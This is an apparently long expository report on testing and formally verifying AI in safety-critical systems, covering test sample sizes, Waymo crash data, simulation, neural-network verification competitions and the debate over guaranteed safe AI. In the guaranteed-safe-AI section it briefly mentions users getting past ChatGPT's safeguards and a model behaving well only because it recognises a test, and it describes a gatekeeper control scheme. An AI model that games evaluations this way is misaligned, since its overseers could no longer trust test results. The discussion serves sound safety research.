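| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.02% | about 15,000 | about 23,700 | about 31,500 |

The tester has to choose the column before starting. Someone who plans 59 tests but extends the series to 93 if there is one failure will accept a system with a 5% failure rate about 7.5% of the time. This is one practical reason for ISO's rule that thresholds be set in advance.

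A short test often rejects good systems. Detector B, from the earlier comparison, errs in 2.5% of rainy images, half the permitted rate, but has only a 22% chance of processing 59 rainy images without an error. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a test that limits the chances of both rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. With each chance set at 5%, distinguishing a failure rate of 2.5% from one of 5% takes about 606 images. For the sign system, distinguishing a failure rate of 0.0001 from one of 0.0002 takes about 158,000 approaches.

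All these numbers hold only if the tests are independent and the mix of cases within the condition matches what occurs in use. Fifty-nine consecutive frames from one foggy morning are not independent, so they count as closer to one test than to 59.

### Rare conditions and combinations

Fog makes up 1% of use, so a tester who samples at random needs about 5,900 images to expect 59 foggy ones, and about 7,200 to be 95% sure of getting at least 59. A random sample of 59 images would contain no fog more than half the time. Testers therefore usually collect images of each condition on purpose.

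Testing combinations of conditions requires many more examples. If fog and a dirty lens each occur in 1% of use and are independent, they coincide in 0.01% of it, so finding 59 examples by random sampling would take about 590,000 images. Four kinds of weather, three levels of light and two states of the lens make 24 combinations, which need 1,416 targeted tests at 59 each. Testing each combination at 95% confidence is enough to reject a bad system, because a system that exceeds the limit in any combination has at most a 5% chance of passing there, and so at most a 5% chance of passing everywhere. But the extra tests make a good system more likely to fail. A detector that errs in only 0.1% of images, fifty times better than required, has a 24% chance of making no errors in all 1,416 tests.

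Testing only pairs of values reduces the number of images needed. Ten attributes with four values each have only 720 pairs of values, and each image covers 45 of them. A perfectly balanced design could therefore test every pair 59 times with as few as 944 images. However, Wiesbrock objects that combinatorial tests do not reflect how often situations occur. The 59 images for "fog and darkness" would be spread evenly across the values of the other eight attributes, even though some of those values are rare in use. The design is good for finding failures caused by two attributes together, but its pass rate is a poor guide to the failure rate on the road.

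### Very low failure rates

Safety targets for whole vehicles are much lower than 5%, and testing alone soon becomes impractical. In 1993, two papers made this point about software for aircraft and other life-critical systems, where a target might be one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing that at 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one machine. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA added that engineers cannot escape by combining several versions of a program, since they would have to show that the versions fail independently, which is just as hard to test. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini put the limit in Bayesian terms. An observer who starts with no preference among failure rates, and sees $t$ hours without a failure, should give a probability of

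$$\int_0^\infty t\,e^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\tfrac12$$

to another $t$ hours without one, where $\lambda$ is the failure rate. A month of flawless operation justifies even odds on a second month, and any stronger confidence has to come from other evidence.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. That was far more than any test fleet had driven at the time.

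### Driverless cars after 271 million miles

Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, has now nearly covered that distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of people driving passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It also weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

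| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals are calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages, assuming that crashes are independent and the benchmark is exact. For example, there were about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

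Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, have found a similar pattern in older data. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas. Until a rule change in June 2025, companies had to report even slight scrapes to the federal government, while people often don't report crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each crash description and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported. That left 64 Waymo crashes, a rate 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

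Both studies found that Waymo's cars crash much less than human drivers do on similar roads, but the size of the gap depends on the benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while that of Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo adjusts police figures for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, which accounts for a factor of about 1.5 of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets its cars use, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that even comparisons adjusted for mileage depend on the choice of benchmark, place and ODD.

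Empty cars also lower the injury figures, and nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined crashes of driverless cars from all companies that report to the federal government. Among the more severe crashes, 28% involved an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. For occupied driverless cars alone, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the difference. Waymo points out that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and its airbag crashes are down by the same 82%. This is good evidence that its cars crash less, but some of the reduction in injuries still comes from cars being empty.

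The intervals assume that crashes do not cluster. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, show how this assumption can mislead, using California records of 479 times test cars left autonomous mode between 2017 and 2019. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent, and once the analysis allowed for this extra variation, an apparent improvement over time could no longer be distinguished from chance. Doubling the variance of Waymo's injury crashes would widen the interval in the table by only about a point at each end, but clustering matters much more where there are few events.

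### Conditions hidden in the mileage

The fleet-wide figures are averages over use, like the mean error rates of the two detectors, and they are much weaker evidence about any single condition. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 3% above it in Austin. The Austin figure rests on two crashes in little more than half a million miles, which is compatible with anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. For crashes involving cyclists, the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate was 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, based on three crashes. Waymo's later data show 9 cyclist injury crashes, compared with 65 expected from the benchmark. The two results are not directly comparable, because Teoh and colleagues also counted crashes without injuries, and federal reports are more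 likely than police records to include very minor contacts with cyclists.

Crash rates by weather and light are even harder to estimate. Of the 64 crashes, 2 happened on wet roads and 26 (41%) in the dark. Teoh and colleagues could not turn these counts into rates because nobody had published the miles driven in each condition. Human drivers had a smaller share of their crashes in the dark (27%), but Waymo's cars may simply drive more at night. Waymo's own benchmark does not adjust for time of day, and its five areas have almost no snow. Even after 271 million miles, these figures do not give a buyer the evidence for a limit on the crash rate in heavy rain.

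Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported that the cars in Austin and Atlanta kept passing the stop arms of school buses while children were getting off. In those two areas, Waymo's rates of injury crashes are 84% and 87% below the benchmark. Passing a stop arm does not raise the crash rate if no child is hit, so cars can crash rarely and still break a rule in a specific situation. A test that required the cars to stop for school buses every time would have revealed the fault without waiting for a crash.

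Some critics also say that the public lacks raw data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that anyone can download the crash records and that outside journalists check them. That is true of the crash records, but the mileage figures come from Waymo itself. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

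Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a fleet "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo likewise uses these figures as a check after deployment and relies on a separate safety case to decide whether a system is safe enough to release.

### Scenarios and accelerated tests

Engineers can create rare conditions instead of waiting for them. In a scenario test, they choose a situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, and vary the car's speed, the pedestrian's distance and the visibility. They run each version in a simulator or on a test track and record whether the car responds correctly.

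*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of 14 behavioural competencies and crashed about once every 332 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also found previously unknown unsafe scenarios. Rejecting a system this far from its target takes a modest number of tests, far fewer than accepting one close to the target.

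Pan and colleagues describe such work as accelerated testing, a term from reliability engineering. Testers can run more tasks in less time, feed the system corrupted or adversarial data, or impose a harsh environment such as bad weather or failing tools. The failure rate in an accelerated test differs from the rate in use, and testers can convert one into the other only if they know how much more often each situation occurs in the test than in use.

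*Importance sampling* does this with weights. Let $P$ be the distribution of situations in use and $Q$ the one in the test. Then

$$\Pr\nolimits_P(\text{failure})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\Big[\mathbf{1}[x\text{ causes failure}]\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\Big]$$

provided that $Q$ includes every situation in which the system can fail. If a simulator produces fog in 25% of its runs instead of 1%, 59 foggy runs take 236 runs in total rather than 5,900, and each foggy failure counts for one twenty-fifth towards the overall rate. A mistaken estimate of how common fog is would distort that overall rate, but not the measured failure rate within fog.

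### Splitting a rare event into steps

For failures that are rare even within a condition, ISO describes *multi-level splitting*. The tester reaches the failure through a series of less unlikely events. In a pedestrian scenario, these could be ever smaller gaps between the car and the pedestrian, ending in a collision:

$$\Pr(\text{collision})=\Pr(E_1)\,\Pr(E_2\mid E_1)\cdots\Pr(\text{collision}\mid E_{m-1})$$

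1. Run 1,000 random versions of the scenario and keep the tenth with the smallest gaps.
2. Make small random changes to the surviving versions to produce 1,000 new ones that all come at least as close.
3. Repeat until the surviving versions end in a collision.

If each of six steps has a probability of 1 in 10, the collision has a probability of one in a million. The tester has used about 6,000 runs to estimate it. In the ideal case, with independent runs at each step, the typical error of the estimate is about 23%. Plain random sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision.

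This efficiency depends on near misses leading towards failures. A detector that mistakes one painted building for a bus may show no near misses on similar buildings, so the search can miss the failure and return an estimate that is far too low. ISO therefore distinguishes these statistical methods from formal verification, which can provide guarantees. However, statistical methods can explore more of the input space and produce examples of failure.

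A simulator can give a precise estimate that is wrong because the simulation differs from real conditions. If its fog lacks the glare of real headlights, more runs will not correct the error, and the tester needs real foggy images to check against. Waymo reports that in simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This provides some evidence about deaths, which road driving has not yet covered enough miles to measure. But the sample contains only crashes that people caused, so it cannot reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

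### Evidence after a software update

Pan and colleagues argue that test evidence applies to the exact configuration tested, and that engineers must document any change and retest the parts it affects. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, told Streetsblog NYC, "When you make a big change to software, you might find new problems."

Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many software releases. This makes the average more precise but can hide a bad release. If one release had driven 10 million of those miles with the human rate of injury crashes, the overall reduction in injury crashes would have been about 79% instead of 82%. Waymo says splitting the mileage by release would weaken the statistics, and that it evaluates each new release separately before deployment.

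Restarting the mileage count after an update is feasible for some claims. To show at 95% confidence that a new release has a lower rate of serious crashes than the benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so they could cover that distance within weeks or a few months, though only after the release was on the road. A comparable claim about deaths would again take hundreds of millions of miles, and the company would probably change the software before then. Engineers who want to count the old miles have to argue from other evidence that the update made nothing worse.

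Before releasing a new version, engineers can run it and the old version on the same scenarios, which gives the precision of a paired test. They also need fresh scenarios, because developers may have tuned the new version to the old ones. ISO's draft requires a re-evaluation to repeat the original verification and validation and record how the network and its domain have changed. If a network keeps learning in use, testers must assess each update on the previous data distribution as well as the new one, so that they can detect an update that improves performance in snow but worsens it in fog.

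A network can need new tests even if it hasn't changed. Moving it to a car's onboard chip may reduce the precision of its arithmetic, so ISO recommends checking that it still meets its thresholds after the move. During use, ISO requires operators to collect representative data regularly and check the network against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. For example, a winter with unfamiliar fog could make the pedestrian detector's earlier test results no longer reliable.

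## Formal verification over a named set of inputs

A detector that gets 59 foggy images right could still get the sixtieth wrong. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a specification for every input in a set. For a neural network $f$, the statement to prove has the form

$$f(x)\text{ satisfies }P\quad\text{for every }x\in S$$

where $S$ is the named set of inputs and $P$ is the property that the output must have. The statement covers every member of $S$, so its truth doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. An engineer with a proof needs neither an input distribution nor independent tests, but the proof gives no information about inputs outside $S$.

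In the process described by the 2023 ISO/IEC standard on formal methods, engineers model all possible behaviours of the system, express the requirement mathematically, and run a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A counterexample is an input in $S$ whose output violates $P$, and it is as conclusive as a proof.

Checking every input one by one is rarely possible. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. If each number can stay the same, rise by 1 or fall by 1, the image has up to $3^{3072}$ versions, a 1,466-digit number.

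### One image or every input

A *local* property applies to the inputs near one sample input. In an example from ISO/IEC, a network correctly labels a photograph as a car, and the property requires the same label for every rotation of that photograph by up to 5 degrees. A proof covers only that photograph and those rotations, so any other photograph needs a separate proof.

A *global* property covers all possible inputs. Engineers can write one for a collision-avoidance network because its inputs are quantities with known ranges. Nobody can specify the pixel values of every image that shows a pedestrian in fog, so most proofs about image networks are local.

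The standard defines four kinds of property:

- *Stability* is the extent to which the output stays the same as the input varies. An engineer can set a limit on the variation, or look for the largest domain in which the output is stable.
- *Sensitivity* is the extent to which the output varies.
- *Relevance* ranks the inputs by their effect on the output.
- *Reachability* concerns whether an AI agent can get into a given set of states in its environment.

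By Hornischer's theorem, a useful detector can't be stable by a fixed margin around every image, so engineers must choose which images to require stability around.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of the networks in this section use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Here is a network with two inputs and two such neurons:

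$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

Let $S$ be all inputs with $x_1$ in [0.4, 0.6] and $x_2$ in [0.1, 0.3], and let $P$ be the requirement that $y$ is above 0.1.

The fastest method is *interval arithmetic*, which computes a lowest and highest value at each step:

1. $x_1+x_2$ lies in [0.5, 0.9], and ReLU leaves it unchanged.
2. $x_1-x_2$ lies in [0.1, 0.5], and ReLU leaves it unchanged.
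3. $y$ therefore lies between 0.5 − 0.5 and 0.9 − 0.1, which is [0, 0.8].

This range is correct but too wide to prove $P$. The value 0 would require $x_1$ to be 0.4 in the first neuron and 0.6 in the second at the same time. Interval arithmetic allows this because it does not track that both neurons receive the same $x_1$.

Exact reasoning accounts for the fact that both sums depend on the same $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both sums are positive throughout $S$, so ReLU has no effect and $y=(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)=2x_2$. The output lies in [0.2, 0.6], so $P$ holds.

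*Branch and bound* reaches the same result by splitting $S$ into parts and bounding each part separately. If the range of $x_1$ is cut in half, the interval method gives a lower bound of exactly 0.1 in both halves, which is just short of what a proof needs. If the range is cut into quarters, the lower bound rises to 0.15, which is enough.

The problem becomes harder if $x_2$ may go up to 0.5, because $x_1-x_2$ then lies in [−0.1, 0.5] and the second neuron may be on or off. An exact solver treats the two cases separately. When $x_1\ge x_2$, $y$ is still $2x_2$, which is at least 0.2. When $x_1<x_2$, $y$ is $x_1+x_2$, which is more than 0.8. With 300 undecided neurons there could be $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$, although a good solver can rule out most of them early.

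A compromise is to enclose the undecided neuron between straight lines. For $z=x_1-x_2$ in [−0.1, 0.5], ReLU($z$) is never above the line $\tfrac{5}{6}(z+0.1)$, and substituting this line gives

$$y\;\ge\;\tfrac16x_1+\tfrac{11}{6}x_2-\tfrac1{12}\;\ge\;0.167$$

| Method | Lower bound on $y$, $x_2$ up to 0.3 | Lower bound on $y$, $x_2$ up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | 0 |
| Straight lines | 0.2 | 0.167 |
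| Exact cases | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The straight-line bounds prove that $y$ is above 0.1 without any case split. If $P$ required $y$ to be above 0.18, the bounds would be too loose to prove it on the wider set, even though the property is true, and a tool that used only such bounds would return "unknown". A *complete* method always finds a proof or a counterexample given enough time. The best current tools combine both approaches, using fast bounds first and splitting into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

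### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision with another. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. It takes five inputs describing the state of the two aircraft and scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that extends a standard method for linear inequalities to ReLU, and used it to check ten properties. One property is that the system never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

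*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the original checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 of the statements and found counterexamples to the other 47, so about a quarter are false. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries quickly computed bounds, solved about half of the problems.

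The 2026 competition also included 50 new monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu networks. A monotonicity property requires an output to move in one direction as an input increases. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50. A network proven to satisfy some properties can still fail others that nobody had checked.

### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part. Each problem consisted of a network, a set $S$, a property $P$ and a time limit, and the main track had 3,373 of them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple solved 46%. The winner's results varied greatly between groups of problems:

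| Networks | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
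| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winning tool proved all 18 properties of the largest network, but some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet 77 of their problems remained open because every pixel may change and the transformers' operations are harder to enclose between straight lines. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks.

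The overall 94% also depends on how the proposers chose the problems. For the 100-class classifiers and the transformers, they removed images that a simple bound could settle. An engineer with a different network could have a much higher or lower success rate.

### How many images have a proof

Engineers can attempt a local proof for every image in a test set and count the successes. The share of images that a network classifies correctly, with a proof that no allowed change alters the answer, is its *certified accuracy*. Ladner and colleagues include results for networks trained to make such proofs easier. These are for two networks on small photographs in ten classes, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value, 10,000 images and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

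| Network | Accuracy without changes | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The standard network has higher certified accuracy, but the wider one may be more robust, because a timeout leaves it unknown whether an image is robust. The true share of robust images is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. Adversarial risk on these images is one minus that share, so it is at most 34% for the standard network and 40% for the wider one.

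Certified accuracy is also an average over a sample of images. Each proof is certain for its own image, but the average gives only a statistical estimate of the share of future images that would have a proof. A car cannot run a 1,000-second proof on each new image while driving.

### Wrong verdicts and rounding

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. An unfinished tool had the most such failures, 955, mostly because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and the winner had one.

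The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample; otherwise the claimed proof is accepted. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the next best tool reported 123. Nobody found a counterexample to any of the 200, but the proposers had already removed most images for which an attack could find one. ACT may be a real advance, or it may be unsound in a way these problems cannot reveal. The competition therefore includes some artificial problems with known answers, and others with hard-to-find counterexamples.

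A proof that is correct for exact numbers can be wrong about the running program, because the program rounds at every step. In the two-neuron network, $y$ is at least 0.2 for every input in $S$, but for the inputs 0.6 and 0.1, a computer using standard double-precision arithmetic returns 0.19999999999999996. The result can also depend on the order of additions, which differs between processors. In a network with millions of operations, rounding has many more chances to push the output past a proven limit, especially if engineers reduce the network's precision to fit an onboard chip.

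The 2026 rules address this with a compromise. A counterexample must lie exactly within $S$, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output violates $P$ only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. On 50 adaptive cruise control problems, the winner proved 34 properties, and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. That makes 51 results for 50 problems, so at least one property has both a proof and an accepted counterexample, presumably because of this rule.

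Engineers can reduce the problem of rounding errors by proving a stricter property than they need, if the margin exceeds the largest possible error. For example, they might prove that $y$ is above 0.21 when it only needs to be above 0.2. Some tools, such as PyRAT, can also account for rounding in their own calculations when they run on an ordinary processor.

### Randomised smoothing

For networks too large for these methods, *randomised smoothing* offers a certificate that treats the network as a black box. It builds a new classifier $g$ from the original $f$. To classify an image $x$, $g$ adds random bell-shaped noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, many times over, and returns the answer that $f$ gives most often. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if $p_A$ is above one half, the answer of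 $g$ stays the same for every change to $x$ with a total size below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. (A sharper version also uses the probability of the second most common answer.) The proof considers what happens when the image moves by a distance $d$. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it but still overlaps the old cloud, so the probability of the original answer cannot fall below

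$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma\big)$$

This stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $R$.

Suppose $f$ answers "pedestrian" on all of 1,000 noisy copies, with $\sigma$ at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then $p_A$ is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, and $R$ is about 0.62. If $f$ gives the same answer on all of 100,000 copies, $R$ rises only to 0.95.

The change this allows in each pixel value depends on the size of the image. In a 32-by-32-pixel image, a radius of 0.62 covers a shift of every value by nearly 3 steps out of 255. In a one-megapixel colour image, it covers a shift of less than a tenth of a step, which is far less than fog changes most pixels.

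The formula is a theorem, but $p_A$ is estimated from a sample, so the result is a high-confidence certificate rather than a proof. At 99.9% confidence, an engineer who certifies 10,000 images should allow for up to about ten wrong certificates. The certificate also applies to $g$, not $f$, so the car would have to run the network many times on each image and take a vote. But it covers every change within the radius, including deliberate ones, whereas probabilistic robustness covers only a share of random changes.

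### A network in a loop

A network that steers an aircraft affects its own next input. Verifying such a system requires models of both the network and the aircraft, and the proof has to cover how the two interact over time.

Suppose that an aircraft is taxiing at a distance of $p$ metres from the centre line, and that the network orders a sideways correction $u$ at each step, so the next distance is $p+u$. A verifier has shown that for every $p$ between −1 and 1, the correction is within 0.1 of $-0.5p$. Then

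$$|p+u|\;\le\;0.5\,|p|+0.1\;\le\;0.6$$

An aircraft that starts within 1 metre of the line is within 0.6 metres after one step. That is still inside the original range, so the same argument applies to every later step, and the aircraft stays within 1 metre of the line for as long as it taxis. Interval arithmetic would not show this, because it does not account for the correction opposing the distance. It would add a correction of up to 0.6 metres to a distance of up to 1 metre and get 1.6 metres, and the overestimate would grow with every step.

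The proof assumes that nothing else moves the aircraft. If wind can push the aircraft by up to 0.4 metres per step, it still stays within 1 metre of the line. If wind can push it by 0.5 metres per step, it may end up 1.1 metres away, which is outside the range the proof covers.

The competition has a group of problems much like this one, based on a taxiing controller that uses camera images. Each property requires the controller's output to stay within a margin of a linear rule, and the best tools found 59 proofs and 1 counterexample. The verified network's inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading error and two numbers for the appearance of the scene, rather than real images. A second network generates the image from these inputs. The proofs cover every image that this second network can generate from inputs within the stated ranges, so they don't cover tyre marks or puddles if it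 never generates them. In another group, about the stability of a small drone, the model of the drone's motion is itself a neural network trained to imitate the real physics.

Specialised tools compute all the states that such a system can reach from a set of starting states and check whether any of them is unsafe. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* describes a friendly competition in 2024 in which five of these tools attempted 12 problems, and returning tools were up to ten times faster than before. Four tools took part in 2026, again with 12 problems.

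### Is it the right set and the right property?

Engineers can often choose a set of inputs for which they can find a proof, but that set may cover only a small part of the conditions of use. In one group of competition problems, about indoor robots whose cameras move, the best tools proved 93 of 100 properties. The camera movements are on the scale of 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees, much smaller than the movement a robot's camera would make as the robot crossed a door sill.

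For text, the set can be both too large and too small. The sentence classifiers in the competition detect, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The proposers generated rewordings of each sentence, turned them into lists of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contains these lists. The box also contains points that don't correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless. It may leave out the next user's wording, so the 418 proofs don't guarantee a correct answer for that user.

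The property can be too weak. In the competition's object-detection problems, it holds if at least one predicted box still contains the right object with enough confidence, so a detector that also reported pedestrians who weren't there would pass. The property can also differ from what its author meant. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal specifications are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning, so a proof based on one can give false assurance.

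Proofs have an advantage over fleet testing after a software update. Retraining changes $f$ and invalidates every earlier proof, but engineers can rerun a verifier on the new network in hours, without waiting for a fleet to drive the same number of miles again.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from a network's outputs to their effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of high-risk systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee with three parts:

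- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Without a world model, engineers can verify only the relation between inputs and outputs, such as whether the controller orders a correction within 0.1 of the rule. Verifying an outcome, such as whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway, requires a model of the aircraft and the wind.

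Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing cannot rule out failures that nobody has found. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A model could also behave well in a test only because it recognises the test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4%.

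Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Over 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9% when $\epsilon$ is one in a million, but only 37% when it is one in a thousand. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the evidence for $\epsilon$. If that evidence comes from tests, the guarantee is subject to the limits of testing, because showing a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million independent steps without an error.

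They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which implies that accurate world models are possible. This may be true, but engineers can't inspect a model hidden in a network's parameters. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, adds that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors in its observations or memory can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that engineers can analyse formally, with a measured error, but this is a research programme, not yet a working method.

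Their third reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to write a world model, though its assumptions can still be false.

### Whether the bounds can be tight enough

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model doesn't have to be exact as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature.

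One critic, who had attended the workshop where the paper was developed, replied that it is "risible" to claim that such models can be both sound and informative for the systems that matter. The critic argued that the approach suits closed, well-understood domains, but that its advocates cite current general-purpose AI to show why it is important. Another commenter asked how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which a guarantee against manipulation would need.

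The range [0, 0.8] for the two-neuron network was sound but too wide to prove anything useful. A model of the environment can have the same problem. For aircraft on a taxiway, engineers can probably find bounds on wind and tyre grip that are both safe and tight enough. For a conversation, a model that allows every reaction a person might have would also allow harmful ones, so the verifier could approve almost nothing. The critics' case is therefore strong for open-ended conversation but much weaker for physical control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities, similarly notes that a physicist can usually program a rocket's steering but not the exact method they use to recognise their own mother.

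The critic also thought that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if its makers really had a guarantee. This objection is weaker because the guarantee depends on the world model, and a monitor can check whether that model still matches the world.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, agrees that direct verification of large transformers is unlikely to be practical. He instead proposes a *gatekeeper* between the AI and the world. The AI may produce solutions by any method, but it must deliver each one with a proof that the solution meets the specification, and the gatekeeper blocks anything without a valid proof. For a machine that makes DNA, for example, the specification could be a list of sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The gatekeeper can enforce the list, but the board still has to decide which sequences are safe.

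### Proofs written by AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body, set out to build such gatekeepers through its Safeguarded AI programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that training specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training models to tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. Its first focus is cybersecurity, where the thing to verify is itself a program and the gap between model and reality is smaller.

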